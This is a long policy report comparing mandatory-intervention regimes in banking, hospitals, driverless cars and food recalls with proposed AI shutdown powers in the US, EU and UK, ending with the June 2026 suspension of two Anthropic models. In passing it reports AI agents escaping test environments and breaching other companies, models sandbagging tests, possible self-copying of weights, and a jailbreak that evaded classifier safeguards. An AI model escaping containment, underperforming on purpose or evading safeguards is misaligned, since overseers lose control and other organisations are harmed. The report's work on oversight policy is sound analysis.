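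The rule sorts banks into five categories. These are the ratios in force in June 2026 for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, according to the eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
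| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The leverage ratio compares capital with all of a bank's assets. The other ratios give risky assets more weight, and they differ in which kinds of capital they count. The strictest, common equity tier 1, counts mostly shareholders' money. A bank has to meet every ratio to count as well or adequately capitalised.

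A bank with $100 billion in assets and $6 billion in capital, all of it tangible, has a leverage ratio of 6%. If it loses $2.5 billion on bad loans, the ratio drops to about 3.6% and the bank is undercapitalised. If its losses reach $4.1 billion, the ratio drops to just under 2% and the bank is critically undercapitalised. A loss of about 4% of its assets can therefore move a bank from the top category to the bottom.

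The measures in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* get harsher with each category:

| Category | What becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| Any | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. |
| Undercapitalised | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days. Its assets may not grow until supervisors accept the plan, and it generally needs approval for takeovers, new branches and new lines of business. |
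| Significantly undercapitalised | Supervisors impose at least one measure from a list that includes a forced sale of shares, a merger, a cap on deposit interest rates and the dismissal of directors. Senior executives need approval for bonuses and pay rises. |
| Critically undercapitalised | The FDIC restricts the bank's activities. Within 90 days supervisors appoint a receiver or conservator to take the bank over, or justify doing something else. |

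If an undercapitalised bank doesn't produce an acceptable plan, supervisors must treat it as significantly undercapitalised.

The 90-day rule has exceptions, but they are hard to use. Supervisors can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and they record why it would work better. Their decision lapses after a further 90 days unless they make it again. A later test covers the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after the bank became critically undercapitalised. If the bank is critically undercapitalised on average during that quarter, supervisors must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several conditions, such as a positive net worth, and the heads of the supervising agency and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

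The law therefore leaves supervisors a good deal of choice about what action to take. Its main effect is to make inaction harder. A supervisor who wants to wait must now persuade a second agency, put the reasons in writing, and do both again three months later. None of this was required before 1991.

If a bank's failure costs the fund more than $50 million, the agency's inspector general must investigate how the agency supervised the bank and publish the findings on request. A director dismissed under the rule can petition for reinstatement within 10 days. The agency must normally hold a hearing within 30 days and decide within 60 days of the hearing.

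### The rule in the 2008 crisis

The rule faced few serious tests before 2007, because few banks were failing. In February 2007 GAO found that supervisors generally applied it properly, and in most of the cases it reviewed they had responded to problems before capital fell. The crisis that followed was much harder on the rule. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period:

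- 270 had failed, and every one of them had cost the insurance fund money;
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks;
- 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the fund;
- 30 were open and off both lists.

Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule. The median failure cost the fund 27.7% of the bank's assets if the bank had gone through the process and 29.1% if it hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated the saving at one to three percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

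This comparison may understate the rule's benefits because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and a bank that survived for that reason doesn't appear in the figures. State supervisors facing political pressure also found it easier to close a bank when federal law required it. The 90 days' notice gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, and the FDIC said they bid more as a result.

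But the rule acted late. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. Loan losses reduce capital only after the bank recognises them, which can be long after the borrowers got into trouble. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a supervisor's watch list, on average for over a year before they failed. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action until the last days before the bank failed or triggered the rule.

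GAO tested whether other measures would have given more warning. A large rise in overdue and non-paying loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. A model that combined several measures was better than capital alone at identifying the 25 banks the rule missed. In early 2008, the model gave those banks an average failure risk of about 20% for the following year, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

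If the model is accurate, four out of five banks with a 20% risk of failing within a year will survive it, so an early trigger should set off a mild measure, such as a compulsory plan or a freeze on growth.

In 2011 GAO recommended that supervisors consider triggers other than capital. The supervisors set up a working group and raised the capital ratios in 2013, but GAO records that they added no other triggers. The Federal Reserve also proposed early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies in 2012 but never finalised them.

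### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Many of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB put much of the money into long-term securities while interest rates were low. Those securities lost value when rates rose, and the bank had removed its protection against rising rates, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which the 1991 law required.

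Accounting rules let a bank value securities it intends to hold to maturity at roughly what it paid for them, so much of the loss didn't show up in SVB's capital. At the end of 2022 its holding company reported common equity tier 1 capital of 12%, above the average for banks of similar size, so prompt corrective action gave supervisors no reason to intervene. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review. California closed the bank on 10 March. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, down from an early estimate of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

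SVB's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had noticed that something was wrong. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) counts the formal warnings they sent:

| Warnings to SVB | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needing attention | 10 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Needing immediate attention | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Fifteen of these 68 warnings concerned risk management or liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand). Federal Reserve officials told GAO that SVB had three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervision programme. In July 2022 they began an informal enforcement action, the milder of two kinds, but hadn't finished it when SVB failed eight months later.

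The Federal Reserve's procedures listed ten factors for examiners to consider before escalating. One was the number of open warnings, but the procedures set no threshold. Officials defended this by saying that fixed criteria could leave examiners little room to respond to new risks. Most of the SVB examiners GAO interviewed thought the procedures were clear, but they hadn't escalated in time. GAO (2024) later reported that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for governance and risk management, which may also have delayed escalation.

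GAO concluded that triggers other than capital would lead to earlier action. The FDIC agreed that such triggers could help banks avoid the mistakes behind recent failures, but noted that the factors behind past crises may not matter in the next one. For example, in GAO's 2011 model, a bank with more securities was less likely to fail because it could sell them quickly to raise cash. Anyone who built a trigger on that finding would have counted SVB's securities in its favour.

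A trigger based on unresolved warnings avoids this problem, since examiners can write a warning about any new danger they find. The FDIC moved toward such a trigger after Signature Bank failed, two days after SVB. The FDIC had told Signature in 2018 to improve its liquidity planning, and those recommendations were still open in 2023. It took its only enforcement action against the bank one day before the failure. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider escalating any serious concern that remains uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to explain in writing if they decide not to. Under that rule, they would have had to consider escalating their concerns about Signature as early as 2019. The FDIC told GAO that it planned to go further and expect examiners to escalate.

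Others have moved more slowly. According to GAO, Congress had not acted on the idea of new triggers by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its escalation procedures in August 2026.

### A nurse's right to call

On an ordinary hospital ward, a nurse who worries about a patient traditionally calls a junior doctor, who may call a senior one. Either doctor can decide to wait, and the nurse may hesitate to challenge that decision. If the hospital has a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, the nurse can call it without going through either doctor when the patient meets set criteria, such as a pulse below 40 or above 140. The criteria usually include serious worry about the patient, so the nurse can call even if every measurement is normal.

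The largest early test was MERIT, an Australian trial published in 2005. It randomly assigned 23 hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team or to carry on as before. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, researchers collected data for two months, hospitals introducing a team trained their staff for four months, and the teams then operated for six. The control hospitals kept their existing cardiac arrest teams, and nobody publicised the study there. The researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

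MERIT found no significant benefit. Part of the reason may be that staff didn't call the teams often enough. MERIT reported that they called for only about 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If a team prevents a third of the bad outcomes among the patients it sees, but sees only 30% of those who need it, it prevents about 10% overall, which is hard to detect among hospitals that already differ widely.

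*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* points out that the hospitals in the MERIT trial differed so much that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect a moderate benefit. That study covered a single hospital, where staff had 12 months to prepare instead of four, and it found lower long-term mortality after the hospital introduced the team. Its staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, compared with 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. Longer preparation may explain some of this gap, but patients recovering from major surgery are also sicker than the average patient, so more calls would be expected anyway.

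MERIT's choice of outcomes may also have hidden a benefit. The trial counted every unplanned admission to intensive care as a bad outcome, but a team that does its job well will sometimes send a patient there earlier.

Later evidence is more favourable but less rigorous. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, analysed admissions to hospitals across Melbourne and found lower mortality once a team had been in service for two years, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and year of admission. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System*, a Canadian study, cites research linking the teams to fewer cardiac arrests and deaths. Reviews that pool many studies generally find fewer cardiac arrests and, less consistently, fewer deaths. However, many of the pooled studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced a team,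 and other parts of its care may have improved in the meantime.

England now gives families the right to call as well. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after doctors at a London hospital failed to act on her parents' concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Under Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service began to introduce in 2024, patients, relatives and staff can ask a separate team for an urgent review at any hour. Staff also have to ask patients every day how they are feeling and record the answer, so the hospital doesn't depend entirely on someone being willing to call.

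### A duty to act and a right to call

The two systems override different people and fail in different ways:

| | Prompt corrective action | Rapid response team |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A ratio | A person's call |
| What must then happen | Supervisors act | The team examines the patient |
| Whose consent it bypasses | The bank's | The treating doctor's |
| Usual failure | The ratio falls too late | Nobody calls |

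A nurse's call brings in people who decide what to do, but unlike Toyota's Andon cord, it doesn't stop anything by itself. A mistaken call takes up some of a team's time, so it is reasonable to let many people call and to accept worry alone as a reason.

An AI version of the bank rule would require a regulator to act. Suppose a law required developers to log every serious safety finding and report any still open after 30 days. The regulator would then have to demand a plan within a week. After 60 days it would have to stop the developer from adding new customers or tools to the system. After 90 days it would have to order a restriction on the existing system, unless it published its reasons for waiting, and that exception would expire after another 90 days. None of the state laws described earlier gives an agency these powers or requires it to use them.

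Such a law might have helped with OpenAI's agents in 2026. With a 30-day limit, the first sighting in late May would have reached a regulator by late June, before the breach of Hugging Face. But this assumes the team that saw the agent had logged it as a serious finding.

An AI version of the hospital rule would give certain people, perhaps a developer's employees, an operator's staff or an outside evaluator, the right to summon an independent team. The team would have to arrive within a fixed time. It could read the logs and apply a mild measure, such as disconnecting an agent from other software, while it investigated. The OpenAI employees who saw the agent in May could have called such a team without first persuading their managers. The team would also have chosen which events to examine, unlike the outside firms that later investigated the breach.

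Calls can be worthwhile even if most are false alarms. If a visit costs $20,000 and 8.7% of calls are correct, as in the earlier example, visits pay for themselves when the average correct call prevents more than about $230,000 in damage.

MERIT suggests that people may not use such a rule just because it has been passed. A junior engineer who calls in a team over a profitable product has more to fear from colleagues than a nurse does, and may own shares in the company. California's whistleblower protection reduces the risk of retaliation but doesn't require anyone to respond to a call. A developer would have to train staff and let them practise making calls. It should also publish both the number of calls and the number of incidents that met the criteria but led to no call, because a year without calls could mean either that the company is safe or that its staff are afraid to call.

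### AI has no pulse to measure

AI has no measure of danger comparable to a patient's pulse or a bank's capital ratio. Two nurses who take the same patient's pulse will get nearly the same number, and doctors know roughly what is normal for an adult. A capital ratio is more artificial, but accounting rules define it and auditors check it. A developer's own test threshold, such as xAI's, is of little help in judging the danger of an agent that can move money, and a model can deliberately do badly on a test.

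Without an agreed measure of danger, the bank rule is harder to apply to AI than the hospital rule. A law that forces a regulator to act needs a condition that a court can check, because otherwise the regulator can always argue that the condition hasn't arisen. Under the hospital rule, a person only needs to be worried to call a team. AI companies could therefore introduce a similar right now, before researchers agree on how to measure danger.

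A regulator's duty to intervene would have to depend on things that people can already count, such as how many serious findings are open and how old they are. These figures show whether the developer is dealing with the dangers it knows about, which SVB and Signature failed to do, but they don't measure how dangerous a system is. A developer could also improve its figures by recording fewer findings or closing them early. Bank examiners work for the supervisor, so a bank can't withdraw their warnings. An AI law would similarly need outside evaluators who write the findings and decide when the developer has resolved them. Until such evaluators have regular access to developers' systems, the count would depend largely on the developer's honesty.

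The timescale is also different. A 90-day deadline suits a bank that is slowly losing money on loans, but it was useless against a two-day bank run, and an AI agent can do serious damage within hours. A duty based on old findings would catch long neglect, but it wouldn't replace the faster automatic blocks.

Closing a bank also works better than closing an AI system because the FDIC can take over a failed bank and sell it or keep it running for a while. Customers usually get their insured money back quickly. If a regulator withdrew a model that hospitals relied on, no equivalent institution would be there to run it safely while somebody repaired it. Supervisors hesitated to close banks even with the FDIC ready to step in, so an AI regulator without such a partner would have even more reason to delay.

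## Government power to order a system stopped

An official who thinks an AI system is too dangerous to leave running needs a legal power to stop it. When the US government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export law. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) called this an awkward solution. The EU has had powers designed for AI since August 2026, and legislators in Washington and London have proposed their own. California's older power over driverless cars, used in 2023, shows how such an order works in practice.

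### How California stopped Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for testing and deploying cars without a driver, effective immediately.

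The DMV's legal grounds were its findings that the cars were unsafe for the public, that Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk, and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also cited a rule under which it "shall immediately suspend" a testing permit if people's safety on the road requires it. The DMV uses its judgement to decide whether safety requires a suspension, but once it finds that it does, it must suspend the permit.

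The DMV took 22 days to reach that judgement, and Cruise's cars kept driving in the meantime. The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended when the car stopped. It said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video from the start. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection, but hadn't pointed out the dragging. An AI regulator would depend even more on what the company chose to show, because a crash on a city street has witnesses, whereas a model's logs are on the developer's own computers.

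The DMV could also take milder measures. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise had agreed. Even the October order let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver on board. The DMV set no end date for the suspension but told Cruise what it had to do to regain the suspended permits.

Two days after the order, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

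This order was easier to issue than an order against an AI model would be, for two reasons. Cruise needed a permit to operate, which the state could withdraw, but a developer needs no permit to offer a chatbot in California. Cruise's passengers could also take a taxi, whereas a hospital that has reorganised its night shift around a model may have no substitute ready.

### Recalls that begin with a request

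Under American food law, the government is slower to use force. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall if a food is probably adulterated or has an undeclared allergen, and is likely to cause serious illness or death. But it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution. The FDA must then offer the company a hearing within two days before it can order a recall.

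Congress created this power in 2011, and the FDA issued its first mandatory recall order in 2018, against a company whose herbal products contained salmonella. The power had some effect before then, because a company that knows it can be forced to recall a product has more reason to do so voluntarily. In 2013, the supplement maker USPlabs recalled a product linked to liver damage after the FDA formally warned it that an order could follow.

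For medical devices, the order to stop comes before the hearing. Companies carry out most device recalls themselves, but if the FDA finds that a device will probably cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can then have a hearing before the FDA orders a recall. The FDA may not recall a device from hospitals if removing it would endanger patients more than leaving it there, an exception that an AI law could copy.

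Asking the developer first makes sense when it has found a weakness that nobody has exploited yet, because it knows its own system and may suggest a narrower fix than an official would. If an agent is already breaking into other companies' computers, even two days of discussion is too long.

### The European Union's powers

The AI Act first requires companies themselves to act, without an order from an official. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the operators who use it. Under Article 26, as described earlier, an operator must suspend a system it has reason to think dangerous. Neither duty applies until the high-risk rules take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest.

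Article 79 requires a national authority to evaluate any system it suspects of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough by then, the authority must impose provisional measures on the system, such as banning it from the national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the other member states must restrict the system too.

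Under Article 82, the authority can require a company to remove the risk from a dangerous system even if the system complies with every rule.

For general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises, a scientific panel of independent experts can start the procedure by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert allows the Commission to investigate and, under Article 92, to demand access to the model to test it, but does not itself impose any restrictions.

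Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word "request" is misleading, because refusing can bring the same maximum fine as failing to report a serious incident. To request measures that reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article doesn't repeat this condition for a restriction or recall, which would affect the developer far more. Those measures need only be "necessary and appropriate".

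The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. This resembles the voluntary stage of a food recall, except that the Commission may skip the dialogue.

Articles 79, 90, 92 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026. Until the high-risk rules take effect, national authorities can use Article 79 mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. There seems to be no public record of the Commission restricting a model under Article 93, or of a national authority banning one under Article 79, but the powers are only months old.

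Europe's best-known order against a chatbot was made under a different law, the GDPR. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Like the Americans in 2026, the Italian officials used an existing law. Doing so can be quick, but the law may have little to do with the danger people are worried about, and the company then has to fix whatever the law covers.

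### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the sponsors' draft of 13 July.

**Coverage.** The bill would apply to AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover a company only if the company ran such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, counting its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This would include the largest developers and perhaps a host such as AWS, if it earned enough from reselling a model. A hospital that only used the model would not be covered. Read literally, the bill would also not cover a developer that kept its most powerful model for its own use.

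The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. Each update would have to take into account the burden on small businesses and how developers release their models' weights.

**Technical capability.** Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would need to be able to suspend any account that they or the government identified as a risk, even if the risk was only a breach of the terms of service. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue the rule requiring these capabilities but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies could have to build the shutdown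 capability before they received the standards.

**Graded measures.** The draft bill requires the Secretary only to *consider* requiring companies to be able to carry out graded measures, which include slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This is weaker than the description from Lieu's office, which says the bill establishes a graduated response from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. For a hospital, the move to a backup may be the most important of these measures, but the draft does not guarantee that it would be required.

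Before ordering anything, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible risk would not be enough for an order. In the draft, it matters only for the graded measures that companies may have to be able to carry out. Some supporters describe the power more broadly. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

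This matters for the June case, which Lieu's office gives as a reason for the bill. A weakness that lets users misuse a model's hacking abilities isn't in itself a covered incident, so officials who learned of a similar weakness after the bill passed might still have to use export law. But the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is so broad that it could include trivial disobedience. The requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident would then have to prevent overreaction.

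After finding that an incident has occurred, the Secretary "may" issue an order without the developer's consent, but doesn't have to. The Secretary would have to report to Congress after issuing an order, but not after deciding against one. American bank supervisors have to justify in writing a decision to wait, and a similar duty here would be a small burden.

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check this, by inspecting the site if necessary. The bill sets no minimum notice period, and a developer that sells through a cloud company may not know which hospitals use its model. The cloud company would then have to pass on the notice, though it may not be under any order itself.

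The draft contains no procedure for ending an order once the danger has passed. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, or it can go to court, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV told Cruise what it had to fix before restarting its system, but the draft does not require the Secretary to tell a company this.

Breaking the rules on emergency orders could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. These fines are much larger than those under the state reporting laws.

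However, another clause could excuse a failed shutdown, the failure the bill most needs to prevent. Under this clause, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary orders a shutdown and the shutdown mechanism doesn't work, a company that repairs it three weeks later could argue that it never broke the law. Congress could limit the clause to defects that companies find in drills.

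### When an incident begins in a test

The exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing" applies to every kind of incident the bill covers. Read literally, it would exclude even a test in which a system killed ten people. The exclusion's obvious purpose is to avoid discouraging tests. Researchers often try to make a model resist shutdown or hide its intentions, and developers might stop testing for these behaviors if every success counted as an incident.

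But in 2026 the tests were themselves dangerous. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted that agents had escaped test environments and breached other companies. A developer could argue that such an escape was still part of a test, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". This reading could exclude the Hugging Face breach, which the bill's sponsors cite as a reason to pass it.

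Another difficulty is that a developer could argue it isn't a covered entity with respect to an experimental model, which may have no customers and earn no revenue.

A better exclusion would depend on where the effects occur. It could cover only what a model does inside systems that the tester controls or has permission to use. If an agent sabotaged a mock power station, that would still be a test result, but if it stole a real company's passwords, that would count as an incident, whatever its developer had intended. To include unreleased models, coverage would also have to depend on the developer's total AI revenue.

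### Prospects in Congress and the FRONTIER Act

In September 2026, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described the American bill as still at a very early stage. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless both chambers pass it in December.

The FRONTIER Act, described earlier, deals with reporting incidents rather than stopping systems, and would override less strict state laws. The Kill Switch Act also requires incident reporting but has no general clause overriding state AI laws, so a developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government and several states.

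The emergency power in the Kill Switch Act would work better with faster reporting. Under the bill's 15-day deadline, the official who can order a shutdown might first hear of the danger two weeks after the company did. Hugging Face announced its breach, but if an agent copied its own weights, only its developer might know. If Congress took up both bills, it could give the Secretary the emergency power and require the first report within a day or two.

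### Britain's "last-resort" amendments

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed the government to make regulations letting a minister shut down an AI system or an entire data centre. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment with support from members of several parties.

The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The amendment covered harm "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it would have applied to criminals using a model that works as instructed as well as to a model acting on its own, while the American bill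 deals mainly with systems that misbehave.

The amendment had some useful provisions that the American bill lacks. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to comply, hold regular emergency exercises, and report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming operations. The minister would have had seven days to report to Parliament after ordering a shutdown. The High Court could have awarded compensation in some cases, although the amendment explicitly tied compensation to the powers for enforcing the new rules, not to the original shutdown order.

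The amendment's main weakness is that it offered only a shutdown. Switching off a whole data centre would also stop any unrelated services running there, such as hospital records or bank payments, and the amendment didn't require the minister to try anything milder first. It also couldn't have reached a model running abroad. A British company using an American model on American computers would keep its access even if every data centre in London were shut down. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed the amendment, argued that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't stop threats "on its soil", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. His argument is sound for systems in Britain, but much of the danger may come from systems abroad.

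MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but it wasn't among the three amendments they voted on. In early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. TechRadar reports that he stressed the powers would be a last resort.

The government did not endorse a shutdown power, and its actions suggest that it wanted to understand AI incidents before deciding how to stop them. On 12 October it announced that it would explore stronger protection against AI risks and ways to report near misses, working out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI incidents happen. Telecompaper's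 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Ministers may also have thought a separate power unnecessary, because the bill already let them give directions to regulated companies in the interests of national security.

Even a power to gather information met resistance. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised the clause for giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, who sells AI security software, complained in *Cyber security* that the clause did too little. It applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, which Miller says doesn't help with companies that never had any oversight. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the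 clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

By late November 2026 the Lords had added the clause on AI agents, and the bill was back before MPs. If it passes in that form, the British government will be able to ask what an agent did but will have no power written specifically for switching one off.

### Differences between the schemes

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Must they act? | Measures | Safeguards |
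|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-car rules | Road safety requires immediate suspension | State DMV | Yes, after the finding | Suspend or revoke permits | Hearing on request |
| AI Act, Article 79 | A risky system breaks the rules and the company doesn't correct it | National authority | Yes | Restriction, ban, withdrawal or recall | Time to correct, and review by other states and the Commission |
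| AI Act, Article 93 | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Right to be heard |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown | Reconsideration and court review |
| UK amendment NC12 (not adopted) | An AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | No | Shutdown | Report to Parliament within seven days |

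The two powers that oblige officials to act both rely on rules that companies must follow before anything goes wrong. A DMV official can compare a car's behaviour with the conditions of its permit, and a European authority can check a system against the Act. The American and British proposals are for emergencies, which are harder to define in advance, and they leave the decision to a politician. That politician will hear from a large company, its customers and perhaps other governments before deciding, and doing nothing will often be the easiest choice.

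A legislature could combine the two approaches. It could require officials to impose a mild measure, such as disconnecting a model from outside systems, whenever an agent has entered another organisation's computers without permission, which is fairly easy to check. Officials could keep their discretion over a full shutdown, where a mistake would do far more harm and the evidence is more likely to be disputed.

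## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US export order of June 2026 concerned foreign nationals, but within hours nobody could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Some details of that day come from unnamed sources, and much of the technical evidence comes only from Anthropic.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that use such models to find flaws in their own software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5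 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had approved. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

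Amazon's researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, while testing Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon and date the conversations to Thursday 11 June, while The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) dates Jassy's discussion with officials to Friday. Both articles report that he was worried about the most capable models in general, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

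On Friday 12 June the White House phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the caller gave no details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The Irish Times and Herrera and Nolan also attribute the 90-minute figure to people close to the company, though the Miami Herald reports that Axios confirmed it.

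If these times are right, the 90-minute limit was set in the phone call and expired at about 2:30 p.m. The legal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had both models offline by 10 p.m.

### The legal instrument

The letter was, strictly, an "is informed" letter, although TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* called it an executive order and others called it a ban. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell a single company, in private, that it now needs a licence to export something, and doesn't have to consult the public first. Anthropic could apply for licences, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but giving a foreign national access without one could bring civil and criminal penalties.

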